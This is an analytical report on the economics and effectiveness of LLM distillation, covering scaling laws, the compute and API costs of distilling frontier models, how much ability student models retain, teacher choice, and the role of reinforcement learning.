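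Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, fitted a law for students that write their own answers to mathematics problems while a teacher scores each token. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all 25 pairings. Their formula predicts the share of test problems the student still gets wrong at its best:

student's error ≈ 0.97 × N^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (teacher's error)^(0.95)

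A teacher larger than the student is counted as being the student's size. When a student is already larger than its teacher, doubling the student's size while keeping the same teacher cuts the student's error by about a fifth. If two teachers have the same score, the smaller one is better, so the teacher's performance isn't all that matters. The smallest student got 40.8% of the problems right with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one. Every student that was larger than its teacher ended up outperforming it. However, the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, and each result comes from a single run.

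The capacity gap seems to matter less for reasoning traces, which a follower can learn from as plain text. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, noticed that earlier studies had kept only the problems that both the weak and the strong teacher solved, which removed one of the strong teacher's main advantages, its correct solutions to harder problems. They instead used all of each teacher's correct solutions, on 15 tasks where students had plenty of room to improve. Some tasks still showed signs of a capacity gap, but a much stronger teacher usually produced a student that was as good or better. Most of the benefit came from the extra correct examples.

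Kajitsuka and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment on mathematics, and most of the students did worse after distillation than before. These students were recent models that could already reason fairly well, and the new traces may have disrupted what they had already learned.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) compared training on the teacher's probabilities with training on its text for a single task, sorting financial headlines into 35 categories. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its labels used the data more efficiently than training on labels alone, and helped students recover general knowledge. But the students started as cut-down copies of the teacher, which isn't possible for followers of a closed model because they don't have its weights.

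A stronger teacher also doesn't guarantee a better student when the student learns from text. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi-K3 scored highest among the teachers on a test of learning from supplied documents, but its student performed about as well as one taught by the weaker GLM-5.2. Kimi-K3's student matched the typical length of its teacher's reasoning but not its accuracy.

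## What does distilling a frontier model cost compared with training one?

Training a student model on text from a frontier model takes a tiny fraction of the compute that went into the teacher. When DeepSeek distilled DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student, that step took about one two-thousandth of the compute used for all of R1's training. This ratio leaves out the other steps in building the student, so it is a poor guide to what a follower spends in total.

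### A small case: DeepSeek's own students

The six small Qwen and Llama models in *DeepSeek-R1* learned from the same 4.3 billion tokens of SFT data as R1. One pass through this data with the 32-billion-parameter student takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

DeepSeek made two or three passes over the data, which brings the total to between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1,600 to 2,400 times as much. DeepSeek's paper describes training the student models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text, so an outsider with the same text could have trained them too. Epoch AI instead describes the students as having learned from R1's full probabilities.

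*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the compute used in a similar run. Supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 22.1 billion tokens of reasoning took about 9,000 H100 chip-hours. At that rate, DeepSeek's student would need 3,500 to 5,300 chip-hours, which would cost $7,000 to $11,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

The text was also cheap for DeepSeek, because it owned the teacher model. DeepSeek reports that creating R1's SFT data took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000, which is $2.30 per million tokens kept.

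A follower without a good teacher of its own has to pay list prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the output price, DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would cost $172,000. If the follower kept only one answer in four, it would pay about $690,000 for the text, at least fifteen times the cost of training on it.

### A large case: the Claude traffic from Moonshot and MiniMax

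Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, nearly all of them to MiniMax (13 million) and Moonshot (3.4 million). Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The length per exchange is a guess, so the true total could be well outside this range.

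The price depends heavily on how many of those tokens were Claude's output and how many were input. The table uses Fable 5.2's prices.

| Share of tokens that Claude wrote | Average price per million tokens | Cost of 150 billion | Cost of 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $40.00 | $6.0m | $16.0m |
| Half | $24.00 | $3.6m | $9.6m |
| One in twenty | $9.60 | $1.4m | $3.8m |

Lambert's assumption is about the length of each response, which suggests the top row. The bottom row is more typical of agents, which read files and reread their own earlier steps before each action. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do scientific research, Claude Opus 5 read 39.4 million tokens and wrote 2.1 million, about 5% of the total. Moonshot and MiniMax both sought Claude's skills as an agent, so much of their traffic may have had a similar split between input and output.

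The bottom row also covers much less Claude output. If Claude wrote only one token in twenty, the two companies got 8 to 20 billion tokens from it. That is no more than Olmo 3's SFT dataset, which Lambert puts at 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks a developer could reasonably use ten times as much.

These are today's list prices, and the two companies probably paid less. Anthropic's rate card for its previous generation of models lists batched requests at half price. Rereading text that Claude has recently read and stored costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which makes agents' repetitive reading far cheaper. In a joint advisory on distillation, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that Chinese companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

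Even the highest estimate, $16 million, is modest for companies of this size. MiniMax's share of the traffic would cost at most $13 million, and the company spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the cost of a current frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#23)*, estimate that the total effort behind a strong model costs hundreds of millions to billions. The $16 million would be about 5% of the cost of a $300 million training run.

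Training on the purchased text takes even less. Suppose a follower has a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, and trains it on 200 billion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 200 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10²² FLOP

V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the extra training adds a little over 1%. If the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, the extra training takes about 50,000 chip-hours and costs $100,000. That is 50 cents per million tokens, compared with up to $40 per million to buy the text.

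A follower that distills a closed model spends mostly money and uses very little of its own computing power. A company with spare chips could generate the text itself with an open-weight model. At the rate DeepSeek reports for R1's data, 200 billion tokens would take about 230,000 chip-hours and cost less than $500,000. Paying $8 million for the same amount of text from a closed model makes sense only if that model is much better than any the company can run, or if the chips are not available.

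DeepSeek's rate may be unusually low, though. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer to generate its synthetic data and to filter problems for reinforcement learning. The final training runs took a total of 1.5 million. Morrison and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because the supercomputer has different chips and they counted each half of a chip as a GPU. Their carbon estimates are a better comparison, at 675 tonnes for the data and 647 tonnes for the final runs. Generating the data therefore took about as much electricity as training the models on it. When a follower buys its text through an API, all of this work runs in the provider's data centers.

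### What these ratios leave out

A follower that buys a teacher's text still has to pretrain the student, collect prompts, build tasks, filter the answers, run experiments, test the results and usually do reinforcement learning afterwards. Olmo 3 gives a good idea of what this work costs, because its developers distilled from other companies' models and published their accounts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, as the main teachers for the model's reasoning traces. Morrison and colleagues counted the GPU-hours for the whole family, which has 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

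| Stage | Final runs | Experiments and failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 |
| Mid-training and choice of data | 62,183 | 2,418,870 |
| SFT | 21,293 | 278,342 |
| Preference tuning | 1,947 | 65,322 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 |

(Preference tuning trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The table leaves out the 4.9 million hours of data generation.)

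SFT, the stage where Olmo 3 learned from its teachers' traces, accounts for less than 4% of all these hours, so eliminating its cost would barely reduce the total. A teacher can also reduce the number of experiments needed and improve the data at other stages, but the table shows that much work remains even for a developer that uses teachers freely.

The pretraining run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 116 times as many GPU-hours as one SFT run. It used about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Ettinger and colleagues say that Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size trained on roughly six times as many tokens. If so, its pretraining alone took more compute than R1. A follower can skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, as DeepSeek did for its small students, but it then has to accept that model's size and knowledge.

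**Prompts and tasks.** Olmo 3's SFT dataset has 2.25 million examples, and its developers took most of the prompts from collections that other groups had published. About 750,000 of the examples come from one collection of mathematics problems, with 16 solutions to each problem. A follower that wants newer or rarer skills can't rely on public collections, so it has to write the prompts itself or pay to generate them with a model. Training an agent also requires working software for the agent to act in.

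The developers of Olmo 3 filtered the teacher's output by running programs against test cases, removing unfinished traces and deleting answers in which the teacher named its own maker. Using a model as a judge can cost far more than generating the text. In one experiment in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a small model wrote pairs of answers for $16, and a larger one then judged about 106,000 of the pairs for $1,053. The judge wrote more than 12,000 tokens for each pair. With an expensive teacher and a cheap judge, judging would be a smaller share of the total, but it would still add to the cost.

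The Olmo 3 team used 13 GPU-hours on experiments and failed attempts for every GPU-hour of the final supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs. To choose the data, it trained a separate model on each source combined with a standard set of 100,000 examples, and checked which skills improved. It then tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the model) for the 32-billion-parameter version, on 256 GPUs each. Lambert calls this kind of distillation "fundamentally a research problem," and a follower cannot skip the experiments, because text from a teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse for reasons nobody can predict.

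Smaller projects also use a lot of compute for experiments. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project that used 16,000 GPU-hours, of which about 6,100 went to producing a synthetic dataset. The total excludes calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the first training examples.

Reasoning models write long answers, so testing them takes a lot of compute. Tests took 10% to 20% of the Olmo 3 team's compute while it was developing its method on the smaller model.

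The final reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 96,000 GPU-hours, five times as many as its two supervised fine-tuning runs combined. Most of that time was spent generating the model's own attempts, and Lambert points out that a teacher's text cannot replace these.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's published costs are the best-known evidence that a follower can build a strong model cheaply. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training V3, and the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2025 gives the cost of turning V3 into R1. Both costs are calculated from an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H800 chip.

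| Work | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to the widely quoted $5.576 million. The 2.8 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported are believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million for a model like V3. The dollar figure is less certain because it depends on the assumed rental price. The same paper assumes cheaper computing and gets $2.9 million.

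The $5.576 million covers chip time for the training run that produced V3, but not experiments, failed runs, salaries or data acquisition. DeepSeek has not published its spending on experiments, but other developers' proportions allow a rough estimate. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at three AI companies, and the share for Olmo 3 was 18% of GPU-hours. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the compute for developing V3 cost about $24 million to $56 million.

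The later figure, $294,000 for R1, is even easier to misread because it covers only the training stages in the last three rows of the table, which start from a finished V3 and add about 5% to its cost. It leaves out DeepSeek's trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model with other chips, the work of the people who checked some of the reasoning traces, and the training of the six small student models.

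The NSA, CISA and FBI also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of data that, they say, DeepSeek extracted from American models to train V3 and R1. They do not estimate that cost. At $40 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have needed about 140 billion tokens for the data to cost another $5.6 million. Anthropic counted only about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, probably for a later model. At Lambert's assumed lengths, these would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens and cost $60,000 to $150,000. Most of the American models on the agencies' list also came out after DeepSeek published the figure in December 2024, so their output cannot have been used in the training run it covers.

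Adding the purchase price of the data would therefore probably change the total very little. The objection is more serious when estimating what V3 would have cost without any help from American models. If DeepSeek did train on text from those models, it benefited from research and training runs that other companies had paid for. A developer with no teacher model would have to do much of that work itself, and couldn't work out its budget from the $5.6 million or the price of the text.

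## How much of the teacher's ability does the student get?

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that such students picked up ChatGPT's style but very little of its knowledge. Students trained on reasoning traces have since done far better, though how much of the teacher's ability they get depends on their size and on the test.

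### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues gathered nearly 90,000 publicly available examples of ChatGPT's answers. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of this text. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

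On benchmarks, the students did no better than their base models, and training on more ChatGPT text didn't help. The table shows their accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test | 22% | 27% |

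The crowd workers had mostly noticed the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. After 150 million tokens of training, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). In one example, a student model explained a reinforcement learning method in ChatGPT's layout, with an overview followed by a list and a summary, but nearly everything it wrote was wrong.

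Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, so a student could learn a style of answering from it but little knowledge. A larger base model improved the results far more than extra imitation data did. The exception was the small dataset in the style of the test, which closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7-billion-parameter model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one. So even in 2023 a student could learn a narrow skill from text, though not everything ChatGPT could do from a sample of its chats.

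### What reasoning traces changed

Most of ChatGPT's answers in that study gave a conclusion with little of the reasoning behind it. A reasoning trace shows the student how to break up a problem, check a result and abandon an approach that isn't working. A student that has already learned the relevant mathematics can use these methods on new problems. Base models had also improved a great deal by 2025, so students had more knowledge to draw on when using these methods.

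A student model can improve a lot by training on relatively few traces from its teacher. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 920 examples from DeepSeek-R1 raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three projects that used reinforcement learning without a teacher, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored 27.3% to 50.6%.

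The 920 problems came from past AIME competitions, which probably helped the student on that test. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, also rose from 34.9% to 60.0%. It can't have learned much physics or chemistry from 920 math problems, so the traces must mainly have helped it use what it already knew.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-known results come from the small models that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for R1 and for the four students based on Qwen2.5. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

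| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student keeps between 87% and 97% of R1's score on each test. The smallest student keeps 86% on MATH-500, but only 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. Its GPQA score overstates its ability, because the questions have four options and guessing alone would score 25%. The 32-billion-parameter student keeps about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest keeps about 19%.

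The 32-billion-parameter student loses little ability and needs much less memory than R1, but it takes nearly as much arithmetic per token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while the student uses all 32 billion of its own. The 7-billion-parameter student, which needs about a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token, loses 24 points on AIME.

These scores are also uncertain. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and in repeated runs listed in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter student scored from 60% to 80% on the 2024 problems. It averaged about 71% on those problems and 67% on GPQA, where DeepSeek's figure was five points lower. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) retested the 7-billion-parameter student in *OpenThoughts* and measured 33% on GPQA, compared with DeepSeek's 49%.

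Results from a newer competition suggest that the larger student loses more than the table implies. DeepSeek reports that R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training. In the repeated runs, the 32-billion-parameter student averaged about 57%. It kept about three-quarters of R1's score on the new problems, compared with about nine-tenths on the old ones, though DeepSeek may have run its test differently. If the difference is real, either the student had fitted the older kind of problem too closely, or the 2025 problems were harder in ways that hurt smaller models more.

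A student can still improve after SFT, and others have since added reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's students. In results collected by *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), further training raised the 32-billion-parameter student to 79.7% on AIME 2024, level with R1, and a 7-billion-parameter one from 55.5% to 69.8%.

### Where Epoch AI's "several-fold" comes from

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, based on R1's student models, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models. It calls this evidence patchy, and each part of it has problems.

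Distillation from R1 appears to cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a wide range because it suggests the saving depends mostly on the choice of benchmark. Part of the MATH saving also has little to do with the teacher. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 91.6% on MATH, only 2.7 points below the distilled student. The teacher made much more difference on AIME, where the distilled student scored 72.6% and the model trained without a teacher scored 47.0%.

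Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth of the tokens. Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrows the gap to those models. In their results, the improved Olmo 3.1 beats Qwen 3 32B on 7 of 16 benchmarks. It is well ahead at following precise instructions but about 10 points behind on GPQA and 7 behind on LiveCodeBench.

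Epoch AI treats the sixfold difference in tokens as an upper bound on what distillation saved, because Olmo 3's developers also improved many other parts of the training. Another weakness of the comparison is that both models were trained on far more text than the most compute-efficient amount, about 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 was trained on nearly 200 tokens per parameter and Qwen 3 on more than 1,000. Models trained for that long gain little from each extra token, so Qwen's developers might have been able to leave out much of their text with little loss in performance, even without a teacher.

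The mini models run fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But human preferences also made the 2023 students look as good as ChatGPT. Epoch AI acknowledges that the mini models are quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, often those that require recalling many facts. OpenAI can also use logit distillation, which a rival with only API access cannot.

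The R1 evidence is about pretraining compute, the Olmo 3 evidence is about tokens, and the mini-model evidence is about parameters. Fewer parameters mean proportionally less training compute only if the number of tokens stays the same. Epoch AI meant its estimate to describe a student that keeps about 95% of its teacher's performance across many fields. By DeepSeek's figures, the 32-billion-parameter student reaches that level on MATH-500 but not on AIME, GPQA or LiveCodeBench.

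A several-fold saving is therefore believable for mathematics and programming, where the student can learn methods from traces and practise them afterwards. There is no good evidence of a saving that large for broad factual knowledge. Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate any estimate of the saving based on those benchmarks.

### Better reasoning without new knowledge

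A higher score can mean that a student solves new kinds of problems or that it solves familiar ones more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by giving each model 256 attempts at every problem. It defines accuracy as the share of attempts that are correct and capability as the share of problems solved at least once. A model that goes from solving a problem in 3 of 256 attempts to solving it in 200 has gained accuracy but not capability.

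Kim and colleagues compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics: the original, DeepSeek's student, and one they trained themselves. They trained theirs only on problems that the original had solved at least once, with up to four correct solutions to each from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They wanted their model to learn QwQ's way of reasoning without learning any new mathematics.

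This third model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 60% to 68%, but given enough attempts, it solved no more problems than the original. DeepSeek's student, by contrast, solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once, while the original solved 56.7% and made no further progress with 512 attempts.

Training on reasoning style alone even made the student worse at some hard problems. Of the 18 MATH-500 problems that the original had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the third model failed every time on 7, while DeepSeek's student did so on only 2.

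Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. Their evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't prove it, partly because the gap on AIME 2025 is only four problems. DeepSeek's student also trained on 800,000 examples, while the third model trained on fewer than 30,000 from a different teacher, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. If the conclusion is right, a follower needs a teacher's solutions to problems its own model cannot yet solve, and more solutions to familiar problems will mainly make the student more consistent.

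### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find which training data produces the best reasoning students. In one set, they had three teachers answer the same kinds of questions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 31,600 examples from each teacher. The table shows the students' average scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

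| Teacher | After training on mathematics questions | After training on programming questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6% | 42.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6% | 29.0% |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 is the better model on average and scores 8 points higher on GPQA and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Guha and colleagues used QwQ to produce 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on them averaged 55.3% on twelve tests, 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size. The extra examples and a different version of the base model may account for part of this lead, but a student of that size can clearly do better than DeepSeek's did.

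With equal amounts of mathematics data, students trained on answers that another model had verified scored no higher on average (40.0%) than students trained on a random selection (41.6%). A trace that ends in a wrong answer can apparently still contain useful reasoning.

Olmo 3 also learned from QwQ-32B. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says the Olmo and OpenThoughts teams have both had great difficulty switching to the strongest available models as teachers. In Lambert's experience, the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

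Whether a stronger teacher helps can also depend on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3 during pretraining, but that the students benefited from a stronger teacher, Medium 3.1, in post-training. The pretraining result fits the capacity gap, but a strong model's text may also be hard to learn from simply because the student has seen little text written that way.

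Learning a teacher's style can make a student worse. Qwen models trained on ordinary chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 lost accuracy in mathematics, even though both teachers were stronger. In similar experiments with a small Llama model as the teacher, the students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions that need no written working. A little more training on everyday answers that the students themselves had written before distillation usually restored most of the lost accuracy. So the students probably still had the skill, but had learned to write out their reasoning in an unfamiliar style that they used badly.

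This problem is worst for students that already have a settled reasoning style. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) uses base models as students partly to avoid clashes with the teachers' styles, which differ widely. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models tend to write concise traces, while R1's are more detailed.

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) tried to keep a strong teacher's answers while changing the style of the reasoning. Wang started with 5,000 recordings of Claude Fable 5 working as a coding agent, including its reasoning. A Qwen model trained to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers then wrote new reasoning for each of Fable's answers, and a second model helped make that reasoning resemble Qwen's own. Wang also tested answers from two other models and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version of the data.

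| Teacher's answers | Reasoning in the training data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5's own | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Rewritten in Qwen's style | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Rewritten in Qwen's style | 59.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Reconstructed by an earlier method | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max's own | 47.0% | 24.6% |

Training on the rewritten reasoning, with Fable's answers unchanged, raised scores by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+, both tests of short programming tasks. The HumanEval+ gain is only six problems out of 164. Wang trained each student once, and the HumanEval+ score of the student that learned from Fable's own reasoning varied between 34% and 66% during training. The MBPP+ gain is more convincing because it appeared at all five points where Wang tested the students. Wang offers rewritten traces through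 an API and so has an interest in the result.

A familiar style doesn't guarantee a good student. Qwen3.8-Max belongs to the same family as the student, but its traces and answers produced a much worse student than Fable's did. Wang noticed that this student increasingly repeated itself or got stuck in loops. The two sets of GPT-6.1-Sol data had the same answers, so the very large difference between them must come from the reasoning. A follower that has to invent the missing reasoning for a closed model's answers can therefore do it badly enough to ruin the student.

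Developers still choose teachers largely by trial and error, but there may be a cheaper way. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes measuring how well the untrained student predicts the first tokens of each teacher's responses, and choosing the teacher whose first tokens it predicts best. The developer then doesn't have to pay for a full set of traces from every candidate.

If a smaller open-weight model is often the better teacher, a follower may not need a rival's most advanced closed model. Lambert makes this argument about Chinese developers, and adds that open-weight models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. But Lambert expects frontier models to be very useful teachers when a follower moves into a field where its own models are weak, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A follower could use a frontier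 model's solutions to such problems for a first round of SFT, and these problems are also the most likely to teach its student something new.

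## Does reinforcement learning make a model harder to distil?

Reinforcement learning makes distillation a smaller part of building a strong model, because a follower has to run the reinforcement learning stage on its own chips, however much of a rival's text it has bought. But a teacher model can make that stage much shorter, and with some recent methods even a closed model can help grade the student's attempts.

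### How RLVR works and what it costs

In RLVR, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's GRPO procedure then turns the reward into a score that applies to every token of the attempt:

score = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, including any good steps they contain. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

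Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes on writing the attempts, even though writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six. This is because a model has to write its tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. In training, they can process a whole attempt at once.

Many attempts also never reach the training step. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model of the same name, describes a large run in which the model first tries each problem 16 times. If between 1 and 12 attempts succeed, the model makes another 112. Otherwise, Microsoft drops the problem. Microsoft also drops problems where the success rate over all 128 attempts is below 10% or above 80%, because a group with nearly identical results teaches the model very little. Late in training,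 a single attempt can be 128,000 tokens long.

A rival's text cannot replace the student's own attempts, as Interconnects pointed out in February 2026. GRPO compares responses that the student itself tends to write, and the size of each adjustment depends on how probable a token was under the model that wrote it. Even the student's own attempts go out of date, so Microsoft AI discards any written by a copy of the model more than 40 training steps old. A follower can still use a rival's text for SFT, which is a separate stage.

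### Learning to reason without a teacher

Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argues in a June 2026 blog post that people have oversold the effect of distilling frontier models. Millidge says that distilled text mostly provides a starting point in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that "the real capabilities leaps come from the RLVR phases" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). If so, cutting off Chinese developers' access to American models would do little harm to the most important part of their training.

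The best-known evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no example traces. Millidge concedes that this was less efficient than starting from traces and that the resulting model was "slightly wonky".

Microsoft repeated the exercise on a larger scale. MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft put no text it had generated with language models into the pretraining data, and tried to remove AI-written pages from the web data. Reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint that had never trained on reasoning traces. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95.6%) but not Claude Opus 4.6 (99.8%). The model was weaker than its rivals at graduate-level science and agentic coding.

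Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace, because so many are now on the web. Microsoft also used language models to prepare the training problems by extracting questions and answers from textbooks, rewriting them and estimating their difficulty. So the model learned to reason without SFT on another company's traces, but other models still contributed to its training data.

Microsoft also has plenty of compute. Pretraining and mid-training took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The result is good evidence that a rich company can do without a teacher model, but weaker evidence about how much a poorer company would lose without one. Microsoft AI acknowledges that models acquire abilities faster through distillation.

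### What a good starting point saves

Microsoft's filters illustrate how much a model's starting point can matter. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that its first 16 attempts all fail. Even if one succeeds, the full group will almost never reach the 10% minimum, so nearly all the compute spent on that problem is wasted. If SFT on a teacher's traces first raises the success rate to 20%, the problem passes both filters about 97% of the time.

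*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run that began from such a position. Alibaba's Qwen team first trained its largest model on a small set of traces from QwQ-32B, another of its own models. Reinforcement learning then took only 3,995 problems and 170 steps to raise the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 70.1% to 85.1%. R1-Zero took 10,400 steps to reach 77.9%, though the step counts aren't comparable because Qwen used large batches and a different base model. Qwen's model had already reached most of its final score before reinforcement learning began, which is hard to reconcile with Millidge's claim that the leaps come afterwards.

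Training on text can also transfer the results of a long reinforcement learning run. Microsoft's runs sometimes collapsed because of small numerical errors. Microsoft recovered by using supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh mid-trained checkpoint on traces from the failed run. About a million traces were enough to match the model that wrote them. At 20,000 tokens each, a million traces would cost $800,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price, far less than a long run on a frontier model.

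A follower could not expect such a good result. Microsoft's teacher and student were versions of the same model, and Microsoft had the complete traces, which developers of closed models usually hide. Microsoft AI also found that traces from several late checkpoints prepared the student better for further reinforcement learning than traces from the final checkpoint alone, probably because the mix was more varied. A follower with only API access can sample only the finished model.

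Too much SFT can hinder later reinforcement learning. With far more than a million traces, Microsoft's student risked settling into a narrow range of answers, leaving it little to explore when reinforcement learning resumed. The Qwen team kept its first stage as small as possible for a similar reason. A follower therefore can't avoid more reinforcement learning just by buying more text.

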